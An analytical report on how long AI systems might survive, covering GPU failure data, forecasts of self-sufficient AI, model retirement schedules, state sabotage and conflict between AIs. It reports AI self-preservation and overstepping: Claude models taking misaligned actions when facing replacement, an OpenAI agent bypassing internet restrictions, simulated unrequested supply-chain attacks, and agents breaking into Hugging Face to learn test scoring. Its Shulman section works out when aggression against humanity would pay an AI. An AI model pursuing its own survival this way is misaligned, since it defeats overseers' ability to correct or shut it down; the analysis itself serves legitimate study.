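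The longest record is from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years until 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. According to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), two faults could lead to a GPU's replacement: a double-bit memory error and a lost connection to its host computer. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites an average of about 2.8 years before a Titan GPU failed. If the failure rate were constant, it would be 36% a year.

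This figure is hard to reconcile with the number of GPUs that Titan used. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed the records of more than 30,000 GPUs. Titan held 18,688 at a time, so at least 11,300 were replacements, or about 9% of its GPUs a year. A rate of 36% a year would have meant more than 40,000 replacements. The 2.8-year average may cover only the GPUs that failed, which would make it shorter than the average for all GPUs.

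### How many chips would be left

The table uses the earlier formula, exp(−λt), for the share of chips that would still work after t years without replacements.

| Basis for the rate | Chips lost per year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, double-bit memory errors only | 0.3% | 99% | 97% |
| Llama 3, every GPU and memory fault counted as fatal | 8% | 67% | 45% |
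| Titan, from the number of replacements | 9% | 64% | 41% |
| AI Impacts, average life of 5 to 7 years | 14–20% | 37–49% | 14–24% |
| Lablup, every failure counted as fatal | 22% | 33% | 11% |
| Titan, average life of 2.8 years | 36% | 17% | 3% |

The Titan replacements are probably the best guide, since they reflect chips that staff actually removed over many years. They suggest roughly two fifths of a fleet would still work after a decade. At the IBM failure rate mentioned earlier, at most 9% would still work, but only if every fault were fatal.

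All these failure rates come from cool, clean rooms with staff. *SSH-Net* (2026), another analysis of the Titan data, finds that GPUs near the top of each cabinet survived less well than those at the bottom, and that survival also varied across the machine room. It uses a cabinet's location as a proxy for temperature. If heat explains these differences, chips would fail faster as an abandoned cooling system deteriorated. Ageing solder joints and capacitors would also raise the failure rate.

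Broken chips can also put working ones out of use. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) examines training systems in which 64 GPUs have to work as a unit. If 0.1% of the GPUs are broken, the usable share of the fleet falls to 94%, because each broken chip idles the other 63 in its group. With 10% broken at random, hardly any group of 64 would be complete. The paper proposes software that can reduce the loss by letting incomplete groups continue.

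But an AI whose only goal was survival wouldn't need the whole fleet. Eight GPUs in one server are enough to run many current models. If 100,000 GPUs failed at 9% a year, it would take about 105 years to get down to eight, and even at 36% a year it would take 26. These numbers shouldn't be taken literally, since GPUs would fail faster as they wore out and the last eight would be in different servers, but they support the commenter's complaint about partial mitigations. Chip lifetimes limit how long an AI could run at its present scale, but a few copies could last much longer if they had power and someone or something to move parts between machines.

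### How much of the maintenance is already automatic

Software now handles a growing share of fault recovery. *ReviveMoE* cites Meta's training of OPT-175B, in which dealing with failures took up 56% of the time. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that training of Meta's later model, Llama 3, was productive more than 90% of the time thanks to automated recovery, and that a system at the Chinese company ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

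Finding the cause of a fault is harder to automate. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) explains that many errors come without any message that identifies the faulty machine. In Lablup's cluster, automatic retries resumed training in only four of the 12 cases where they were used, though restarts by hand worked even less often, 12.5% of the time. All these systems still depend on people to replace broken hardware, and on the outside world to supply the replacements.

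### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with all the chips, power plants, factories and robots they need, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. The definition requires the population to grow as well as survive, so a group of machines that only kept one data centre running for a century after every human had died would not meet it.

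The definition also requires that the robots are already in place. An AI might be able to maintain a power plant, but if humans were still doing that work when they died, it might not build robots in time. Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to last at most a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own production. She thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten.

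In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview with Clara Collier, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee compare their forecasts for self-sufficient AI. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10%. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

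Lee and Cotra disagree partly about robot hands. Lee says that today's humanoid robots can walk and dance but cannot handle objects nearly as well as people can, because picking something up without crushing it takes the right force and a dense set of touch sensors. Cotra suspects that the robots' hardware is adequate and that their AI is holding them back, as she thinks happened with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make the existing designs useful almost immediately. She is not sure, and would like to know whether someone could build an excellent hand for $100 million or whether nobody knows how.

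Lee's other worry about robots is that they break. A human body works for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. Keeping a million such robots running would take about 52 million repairs or replacements a year. Lee has also seen promising machines spread slowly. When he wrote about Starship's delivery robots six years ago, they seemed about to appear everywhere. They still haven't, although he knows of no technical breakthrough they needed.

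He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Cotra would extrapolate from a clear growth trend once everyone agreed that the robots were good enough. According to the interview, manufacturers have produced thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids so far. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, and no robots wore out, their number would pass one million in the seventh year, 10 million in the tenth and 100 million in the fourteenth. Growth this fast from today's level would therefore fit Cotra's ten-year forecast if a few million humanoids are enough, but not if it takes 100 million.

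They also disagree about tacit knowledge, which is what workers know but haven't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge by then, because automating the work would be profitable. She adds that the systems may also be able to learn an unfamiliar job from textbooks and experiments, doing it badly at first.

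Lee doubts that the profits are so large, since factories have presumably automated the routine tasks already and keep the remaining staff to handle problems. Collier adds that even if chip making is worth automating, companies have less incentive to automate the obscure suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs, just as one language model learned coding, essay writing and conversation together.

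The number of people needed to keep AI systems running may matter more than the date when AI becomes completely self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She can imagine millions of robots doing most of the physical work with only thousands of humans to help. Lee thinks thousands would be far too few, because the remaining tasks would be spread across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile, and other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings. He accepts, though, that an AI could direct willing workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them.

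The strength of AI Impacts' reply about coercion depends on how many people an AI needs. It might be able to control a thousand people by force or persuasion, but hardly tens of millions.

Cotra and Lee would watch for partly different signs over the next two or three years. Cotra wants graphs of improvements in robotic hands and of humanoid robot production, and would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She would also like someone to map the whole chain of AI production and track how many humans it needs. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. Large numbers of cheap, reliable ones would change his mind even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

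Cotra and Lee differ over specialised machines, such as robot arms bolted to a factory floor. Cotra would count these as progress if they took over more of the work. Lee expects them to do 95 to 99% of a job while a person does the rest, so he would see rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra also thinks a superintelligent AI might use microscopic, self-replicating machines instead of ordinary robots, and she puts more weight on this possibility than Lee does.

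In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring an industry's remaining dependence on humans by how much its output would fall if all humans stopped working. She says that in every major industry it would still fall by 100%. Tractors, for example, have greatly increased harvests, but they would stand idle if nobody could do farm work. An industry reaches "adequacy" when its machines can produce anything at all without human help, however slowly. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, and chip and power production to reach it later.

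Cotra, Lee and AI Impacts agree that current AI systems would not survive without the people who maintain them. Nobody has counted the jobs that machines would have to take over, so neither forecast is based on such a count.

### Asking language models for a forecast

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) divides the problem into 21 technologies, including self-repair, spare parts supply, energy, resource acquisition and self-replication. Yamakawa drew up the list with ChatGPT's help, then asked language models to rate the difficulty of each item from 1 (a solution would take a few months to several years) to 5 (it might take more than a century). The models gave separate ratings for AI systems with full human support, with remote support, operating on Earth without support, and operating in space without support.

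In four of the five runs, the items became harder as human support fell. In two of these runs, many items would take AI systems alone on Earth a century or more. In the other two, almost everything would take between several decades and a century, except self-replication and ethical abilities. Yamakawa concludes that full independence without human help would probably take over 100 years at the current level of technology, but that human help could shorten this considerably.

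The fifth run, which used Google's Gemini as one of the first four had, reversed the order. It rated full human support as the hardest case and space as the easiest, with most items in space achievable within a few decades. Gemini's answers are probably unreliable, since it gave opposite answers to nearly the same question, though Yamakawa discusses reasons the reversed order might be true, such as abundant sunlight and a lack of regulation in space. The preprint also dates all five runs to July 2023, months before Google released anything called Gemini, so at least some of the dates must be wrong.

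Yamakawa warns against trusting the ratings much, though he thinks human forecasts without clear reasoning may be no better. The four runs that agree are weak evidence because the models, which are now old, learned from much the same text. The list of technologies is more useful than the ratings, since it shows how many separate abilities an independent AI would need. Some items, such as judging by human ethical standards, seem unnecessary for bare survival. Yamakawa also notes that AI systems could speed up software research much more than hardware research, because faster computers do not make physical experiments run faster. Lee expects a long wait for a similar reason.

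### Whether an AI would have reason to keep people alive

If an AI depends on people, it has a reason not to kill them. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) addresses this argument to AI systems themselves, in the hope that a hostile one will read it early in its development. People make the chips and supply the electricity, so an AI that cooperates with them can gain power faster than rivals that don't. An attack would also provoke resistance and make someone more likely to switch the AI off. Later, humans might still be useful as workers who repair themselves, reproduce and need little energy.

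Turchin adds that killing everyone is irreversible, and an AI that did so might later discover that it needed people. An AI that spares humanity can still change its mind. Sparing people would also require few of a powerful AI's resources. Turchin estimates that a space habitat for all of humanity, at ten tonnes of material per person, would use less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available matter in the solar system.

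The argument that people are useful to an AI weakens as the AI becomes more capable. Turchin concedes that nanotechnology could do the same work more efficiently than people, and that a mature AI might not need them as workers. The argument then depends on the chance that people will have some unforeseen use, which has to outweigh whatever the AI would gain by killing everyone. Turchin also recognises that a young AI has a stronger motive to kill than a mature one, because people can still switch it off. He estimates about a 1% chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer.

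Even when the argument works, it gives an AI a reason to spare only as many people as it needs. If Cotra is right that this number could fall to a few thousand, an AI could keep those workers alive and kill everyone else without endangering its power supply.

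## The view that people and other AI systems are the main danger

An AI that spared its maintenance workers would still depend on people who could delete it. The third view is that deliberate acts by an AI's owner, a hostile state or another AI are a greater danger than any accident. This is compatible with Sandberg and Armstrong's mathematics, which covers dangers that strike at random rather than attacks by an opponent who can choose what to strike.

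### Accidents and opponents

An attacker who wants to destroy a model, unlike a fire, will look for copies in other places. Suppose a model has ten copies, and an attacker has an independent chance q of finding and erasing each one. The chance of losing all ten is q^10, which is about 0.1% if q is 50%, 35% if q is 90%, and 90% if q is 99%. If the only danger is accidents, with an independent 1% risk to each copy, the chance of losing all ten is one in 10^20.

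More copies still help against such an attacker. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year and q is 90%, the yearly risk of losing every copy is about 0.35% with ten copies and 0.005% with 50. But these figures hold only if finding one copy doesn't help the attacker find the next, and it often would. An administrator's records may list every backup site, and one stolen password may open several of them. Extra copies then add little protection, as with any common-cause event.

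Keeping copies on different kinds of software also protects less well against attacks than against accidental faults. Linux machines escaped the CrowdStrike fault, but an attacker who knows that an owner runs both Linux and Windows can look for a weakness in each. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, describe computer viruses with enough AI to adapt to many types of hardware, and suggest that several might spread at nearly the same time. They worry that such viruses could turn robots and weapons on people, but the viruses could also disable the machines that run AI models.

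Finnveden and colleagues likewise treat designed computer viruses as the machine equivalent of engineered pandemics. They worry less about viruses that arise by chance, because evolution depends on copying errors and digital error correction removes nearly all of them.

The argument is weaker on motive, because few attackers would want to erase every copy of a model. A thief wants the weights intact, and a hostile state may only want to delay a rival's project. The owner, however, has access to every copy and ordinary commercial reasons to stop running them.

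### How long owners keep models in service

AI companies routinely withdraw old models to free chips for new ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates for Claude models, and its *Release notes* give launch dates since June 2024. Eight retired models have both dates. For OpenAI, the table covers the main GPT models since GPT-4 that have a shutdown date, and leaves out previews and smaller or specialised versions. The release dates come from endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a volunteer-maintained list, and the shutdown dates come from OpenAI's announcements.

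| Model | Released | Retired, or due to retire | Days in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June version) | 20 June 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 495 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (October version) | 22 October 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 371 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 4 November 2024 | 19 February 2026 | 472 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 360 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 389 |
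| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 389 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 1,319 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 1,082 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 976 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 640 |
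| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 491 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 (scheduled) | 505 |

The median service life is 389 days for the Claude models and 808 days for the GPT models. Service life fell steeply among the GPT models, from more than three and a half years for GPT-4 to about 16 months for GPT-5. Anthropic writes in *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* that it has deprecated most models around a year after release.

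Both medians are probably a little too low, because they leave out models with no end date yet. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, came out in October 2025 and was still in service more than 13 months later. The table also omits Claude Opus 3 for lack of an exact launch date, but including its lifespan of about 22 months would not change the Claude median.

A constant hazard rate fits these lifetimes badly. At a rate of about 65% a year, the median lifetime would be 389 days, but nearly half of all models would be retired in their first 360 days. None of the eight Claude models was retired that early. The hazard from the owner is close to zero for the first year and then very high, because the owner retires models on a schedule. Anthropic now sets the earliest retirement date for each new model exactly one year after launch and gives at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI gives at least six months'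 notice for its generally available models, but as little as two weeks for previews.

### What is lost when a model retires

When a company retires a model, it stops offering it to the public but need not destroy anything. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use after making this commitment, for at least as long as the company exists. Under this promise, retirement interrupts a Claude model's use without destroying the model. Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and stores the transcript with the weights.

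Some retired Claude models are still running. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but paying subscribers can still use it and developers can request access, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Researchers can also apply to use Opus 4.1. Anthropic does not promise the same for every model, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with their number, though storing the weights costs far less.

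A withdrawal can be temporary. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after users protested, and removed it again in February 2026, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that developers could still use the model through its programming interface. That access is due to end in January 2027, though OpenAI may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

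OpenAI's deprecation policy covers notice periods and replacements but includes no promise about weights. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called Anthropic's steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". OpenAI may well keep its old weights anyway, since storage is cheap, but outsiders can't easily check. Its retirements are interruptions too, unless it deletes the last copy of a model's weights, in which case the loss is permanent.

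Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company, so a bankruptcy could end it. It doesn't cover experimental models that few employees used. It protects the weights from Anthropic's own decisions, but not from a fire or an attacker that destroys every copy. If a restored copy is a new system, as the stricter view holds, the promise also does little for the instances that stop when a model is retired.

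A company can no longer end a model once it has published the weights. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* describes open-weight models, including Meta's Llama, as a category that never really retires. Meta could delete its own copies of Llama, but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

### The 2026 pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI also paused or delayed training of some of its newest systems for safety reasons in 2026. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks in August on models meant for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Such a pause loses nothing as long as the company keeps the last checkpoint.

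OpenAI began a wider pause in September, after an AI agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The company stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). At least some of this work must have resumed, since endoflife.date gives 17 November as the release date of GPT-6.2 Astra.

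The pauses were interruptions, but GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI shelved the model's planned public release after internal safety tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The model still exists only if OpenAI has kept its weights.

A model's owner can stop every running copy at once with a single decision, which no accident described so far has done. Owners are by far the greatest danger to current models if destruction means the end of public service, which comes after a median of one to two years. If destruction means the loss of every copy, how often it happens is unknown, and it may be very rare.

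### Sabotage between states

A hostile state has more reason to destroy a model than the model's owner does, but much less access to it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states would sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects, and that this threat could restrain them all. If one state is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, its rivals have strong reasons to stop the project. The state may be able to dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. Its rivals can probably stop the project, because advanced AI depends on large data centres that are hard to hide and fairly easy to disrupt.

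A state that expects rivals to sabotage its AI projects will hold back from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this position.

The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the rival project. It could then secretly degrade training runs, openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and attack the buildings, for example with drones. The last step would be to threaten wider hostilities. To reduce the risk of an accidental war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and find ways to verify what each other's projects are doing.

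*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) makes a common criticism of MAIM, that states could not observe rivals' AI projects well enough for it to work. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show that its researchers have found a much better training method. A state might miss the moment to act, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Supporters of MAIM can answer that spies and hackers would learn a lot about any large project, and that a state doesn't need to be certain of detection to be deterred. Verification would also help, if states accepted it.

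Critics also question the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone. The target might treat the strike as an act of war. It is unclear how much progress in AI would justify sabotage, and a state cannot easily comply with a threat if it does not know what would trigger it. Making the steps public would partly address this, since a state could begin with small, deniable interference and leave time for talks. But during a crisis, both sides would have to agree on what they had seen of a technology that few officials understand.

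Sabotage may also only delay the target, which could spread its work over many sites, bury them or restart from a backup. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to critics, defends deterrence as better than the alternatives. Delay may be enough to deter a state, since one that expects repeated sabotage has less to gain from racing ahead.

If training can resume from a backup, sabotage is only an interruption for the AI itself. The danger of permanent loss is greatest for a secret model still in training, because its developers will let few people hold copies and saboteurs may have corrupted the backups too. A model that the public has used for a year is a less tempting target and probably has more copies.

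Nobody has the data to estimate how often such attacks would happen. They will be rare if deterrence works, but if it fails, two rival states might attack each other's data centres in the same week. That would be a common-cause event for the models stored in both.

### Why AI systems might protect themselves and seek resources

An AI system could also be in danger from another AI. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any goal would give a sufficiently capable AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources. One of his examples is a robot built only to play chess. Nobody programmed it to want to survive, but it has a reason to stay on because it cannot win games when switched off. It would also resist changes to its goal, since a version that no longer cared about chess would play less of it. It has a reason to acquire more computing power and energy, which would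 help it play better. Omohundro expects these tendencies unless designers deliberately counteract them.

How self-preservation affects an AI's lifespan depends on whether the AI has rivals. A single AI that looks after itself would make backups and repair faults, which lowers its hazard rate. If there are several such AIs, each could use the others' chips and electricity, and each may see the others as a threat to its survival.

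### When an AI would prefer cooperation

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replies that these tendencies are less dangerous in an AI that might win a conflict with humanity but could not be confident of winning. Such an AI is less likely to succeed and also has less reason to try. Its choice depends on how it values three outcomes: cooperation, successful aggression and failed aggression. Call these values C, W and L, and let p be its chance of winning. Aggression has the higher expected value if

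pW + (1 − p)L > C, or p > (C − L)/(W − L).

Suppose winning (W) is worth 1 to an AI and losing (L) is worth 0. An AI that gets 0.9 from cooperation would attack only if its chance of winning were above 90%, while one that gets 0.1 would attack at any chance above 10%.

Shulman draws two suggestions from this, in case nobody can make AI systems robustly safe. Developers could build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, which brings C close to W. They could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets from cooperation and what it could get from aggression.

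Anthropic's promise to keep old weights resembles such a commitment, and the company cites safety as one reason for it. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse took what Anthropic calls misaligned actions. If an AI cares whether its weights survive, the promise raises C by making cooperation more attractive. It may also raise L by softening failure, if the company would keep the weights of a model that had rebelled. An equal increase in C and L always raises the chance of winning the AI needs for rebellion to be worthwhile, although an increase in L alone would lower it. With C at 0.2 and L at 0, the AI needs a 20% chance. Adding 0.3 to both raises this to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%.

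Shulman writes about conflict between AI and humanity. The same inequality applies to each side in a dispute between two AIs, but each has to guess what the other will do. An AI that would rather cooperate may still attack if it expects the other to strike first, unless the two can make promises they both believe.

### Conflict between AI systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways that groups of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, systems with compatible goals fail to act together, as when two cars both swerve the same way. Conflict arises when their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate, for example to raise prices, when people would rather they competed. Collusion harms people but poses little danger to the AIs that take part.

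The paper also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely:

- information asymmetries, where one system knows things that another does not
- network effects, where a small change to one system affects many connected ones
- selection pressures, which can favour aggressive or deceptive systems
- destabilising dynamics, where systems react to one another in a runaway loop
- problems of commitment and trust
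- emergent agency, where a group of systems develops goals or abilities that no member has alone
- multi-agent security, meaning new kinds of attack and weakness that appear when many systems interact.

Several of these factors could destroy AI systems even if no system intended to harm another. In a runaway loop, two systems that defend networks might each treat the other's defensive measures as an attack and shut down more and more of the other's machines. Network effects could then spread the damage to systems that had no part in the conflict. Most such failures would probably interrupt systems rather than destroy them, since the backups would remain.

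A war between very capable AIs could do more lasting damage. Turchin and Denkenberger think this risk is neglected because most writers on AI safety assume that the first AI able to improve itself would quickly outpace all others. Others expect rival AIs to negotiate well and perhaps merge. If both assumptions are wrong, several powerful AIs might share the world peacefully, or fight until one AI or a small group is in control. They could fight through cyberattacks, economic attrition or physical war, and switch between these when it suited one side.

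An AI that lost an economic contest might lose its customers and chips while its weights survived on a disk. A physical war could wreck the power plants and factories that both sides need and kill the people who run them. The winner might then not outlast the loser by much, for the reasons AI Impacts gives in discussing an AI that killed everyone.

Friendly goals would not rule out such a war. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that Christian countries fought one another during the Reformation, and that two AIs built to make people happy might disagree over how to do it. They also discuss a proposal from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that AIs could show each other their source code and combine their goals into one. They object that an AI could fake the code it shows.

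How much weight to give this danger depends largely on how likely one AI is to become dominant soon. If one does, it has no rivals left to threaten it, but the AIs it overtook may not survive. If many AIs of similar ability instead coexist for decades, the risk of war lasts just as long.

### How fast the danger from cyberattacks is changing

An AI can break into the computers that run another AI without being superintelligent. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how often models carry out such attacks in simulation. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models were released only eight weeks apart, according to endoflife.date.

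A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a supplier whose software they all install. CrowdStrike accidentally sent a faulty update to millions of machines by the same route. An attacker who used this route could hit many data centres at once, so supply-chain attacks are a likely source of common-cause events.

The test result is no estimate of a hazard rate, because the attacks were simulated and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were switched off. But it is strong evidence against treating that rate as constant. If the hazard rate starts at λ₀ and doubles every T years, the chance of surviving t years is

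S(t) = exp(−λ₀ × (T/ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1)).

If the rate of destruction stays at 0.1% a year, a system has a 99% chance of lasting a decade. The chance falls to 91% if the rate starts there and doubles every two years, and to 23% if it doubles every year. These growth rates are illustrations, and the true rate could also fall, since defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and repair weaknesses first.

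In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, apparently to find out how their test was scored. Published summaries of the investigations mention no loss of stored models.

### An AI that halts by itself

Turchin and Denkenberger also consider an advanced AI that stops because of an internal failure rather than an attack or outside accident. They mainly mean an AI that already controls the world. If it stopped, people would be in danger because power grids and other vital systems might stop too. The AI would also be gone unless someone could restart it.

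Some of the causes Turchin and Denkenberger list are ordinary bugs on a larger scale. The number of states a program can be in grows so fast with its complexity that nobody could test them all. A fault that the first programmers introduced might appear only much later. An AI that rewrites its own code risks a new bug with every version, and has to stop the old version to start the new one. Parts of the AI could also multiply at the expense of the whole. For example, they say a self-replicating rule killed Eurisko, an early self-improving program.

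Other causes are philosophical. An AI might conclude that nothing it observes can justify its goals, and so stop pursuing them. Its goals might contradict one another, or it might finish its task. It might also find a way to give itself its reward directly and ignore everything else.

Turchin and Denkenberger connect these cases with the halting problem in computer science, but they overstate it when they claim that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt. Alan Turing proved that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. The question is easy for many programs, and engineers can design a program so that they can prove how it behaves. The theorem doesn't show that an AI is likely to halt.

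Turchin and Denkenberger call late-stage halting a low-probability event but give no number. They expect the danger of AI failures to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one AI or a group of them gains global power, and to decline afterwards. A superhuman AI could probably design ways to recover from most bugs, such as a safe mode for when something goes wrong. It could also spread its work over many loosely connected parts, as the internet does, so that no single bug would stop everything. But Turchin and Denkenberger think loosely connected parts would be more likely to go to war with one another.

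An AI that halts because of a random hardware error can restart from a clean backup. Backups may not help if it halts because of a contradiction in its goals, since every copy has the same goals and may halt for the same reason. People could still correct the fault and restart a present-day model, but an AI that had replaced all its engineers would have nobody to do this.

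## How to estimate the rate of events that have rarely or never happened

Nobody has seen a major AI model lose every copy in a war, or halt for the reasons Turchin and Denkenberger list, so past cases can't show how often such things happen. The three views differ partly because their defenders use different methods to make up for the missing data. Sandberg and Armstrong assume a failure rate for each copy and calculate from that. AI Impacts works through the steps an AI would have to get right to survive without people. Those who worry most about deliberate attacks rely largely on judgements about what owners, states and other AI systems will do.

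### Counting past events

The simplest method is to count. If events strike independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of exactly k events in T years is

P(k) = (λT)^k × e^(−λT) / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, and the best estimate of its rate, λ, is the number of events divided by the number of years. A Nature survey of extreme disasters counts at least 19 eruptions in the past 13.5 million years that each threw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock. That is about one every 710,000 years. With 19 events, chance alone would typically put the estimate off by about 23% (one divided by the square root of 19).

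The real uncertainty is much larger. In the same survey, the estimated time over which another such eruption has a 1% chance of happening ranges from 460 to 7,200 years. The plain count gives roughly 7,200 years, while 460 years implies a rate about 16 times higher. One reason for doubt is that supervolcanic activity has flared up recently, so the rate may not be constant. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists two published estimates for eruptions of this size, one every 1.1 million years and one every 17,000 years.

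A long-run average can also be wrong for the present. Asteroids at least 1 km across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. But astronomers have now traced the paths of 95% of them, and *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century.

Forecasters often give a chance p per decade instead of a yearly rate. The conversion is

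λ = −ln(1 − p) / 10.

For small chances this is almost the same as dividing by ten, so 10% per decade becomes 1.05% a year. For large chances the rate is higher than that division gives. A 50% chance per decade is a rate of 6.9% a year rather than 5%, because a system destroyed in the second year can't be destroyed again in the ninth.

### When nothing has happened yet

Dividing zero events by T years gives a rate of zero, which is clearly too optimistic. One can instead ask how high the rate could be before the lack of events became surprising. If the rate is λ per year, the chance of no events in T years is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives λ = ln(20)/T, or almost exactly 3/T. If the true rate were higher than that, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no events in T years. Statisticians call 3/T an upper bound at 95% confidence. This doesn't mean that the rate has a 95%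 chance of being below 3/T, because that chance also depends on what one believed beforehand.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply this reasoning to humanity, which has survived natural hazards for at least 200,000 years. They use thresholds of 10% and one in a million. The table also includes the usual 5% and shows the results of all three for electronic computers, which have existed for about 80 years without any event that permanently disabled them all.

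| Record | Years | Highest yearly rate if a 10% fluke is acceptable | 5% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, from Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, from an older Moroccan find | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| Electronic computers | 80 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 6 |

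Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check the reassuring human bounds against other evidence. Fossil estimates for mammals reach 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which is well within the bounds for *Homo sapiens*. The closest thing to an exception is large eruptions, which at one every 17,000 years would be more frequent than the annual bound of 1 in 87,000 allows for extinctions (the paper wrongly says they would be more frequent than 1 in 14,000). But people in South Africa seem to have thrived through the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, so most eruptions of this kind evidently don't cause extinction.

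The bound for computers, 3.75% (1 in 27) a year, is nearly useless. At that rate, their chance of lasting a century would be about 2%. The bound is high because 80 years is a short record, not because there is evidence that computers are in great danger. Even 80 years overstates the relevant record, since the machines of the 1940s shared no software updates or cloud providers. Chatbots built on large language models have been in wide use for about four years, which gives a bound of 75% a year.

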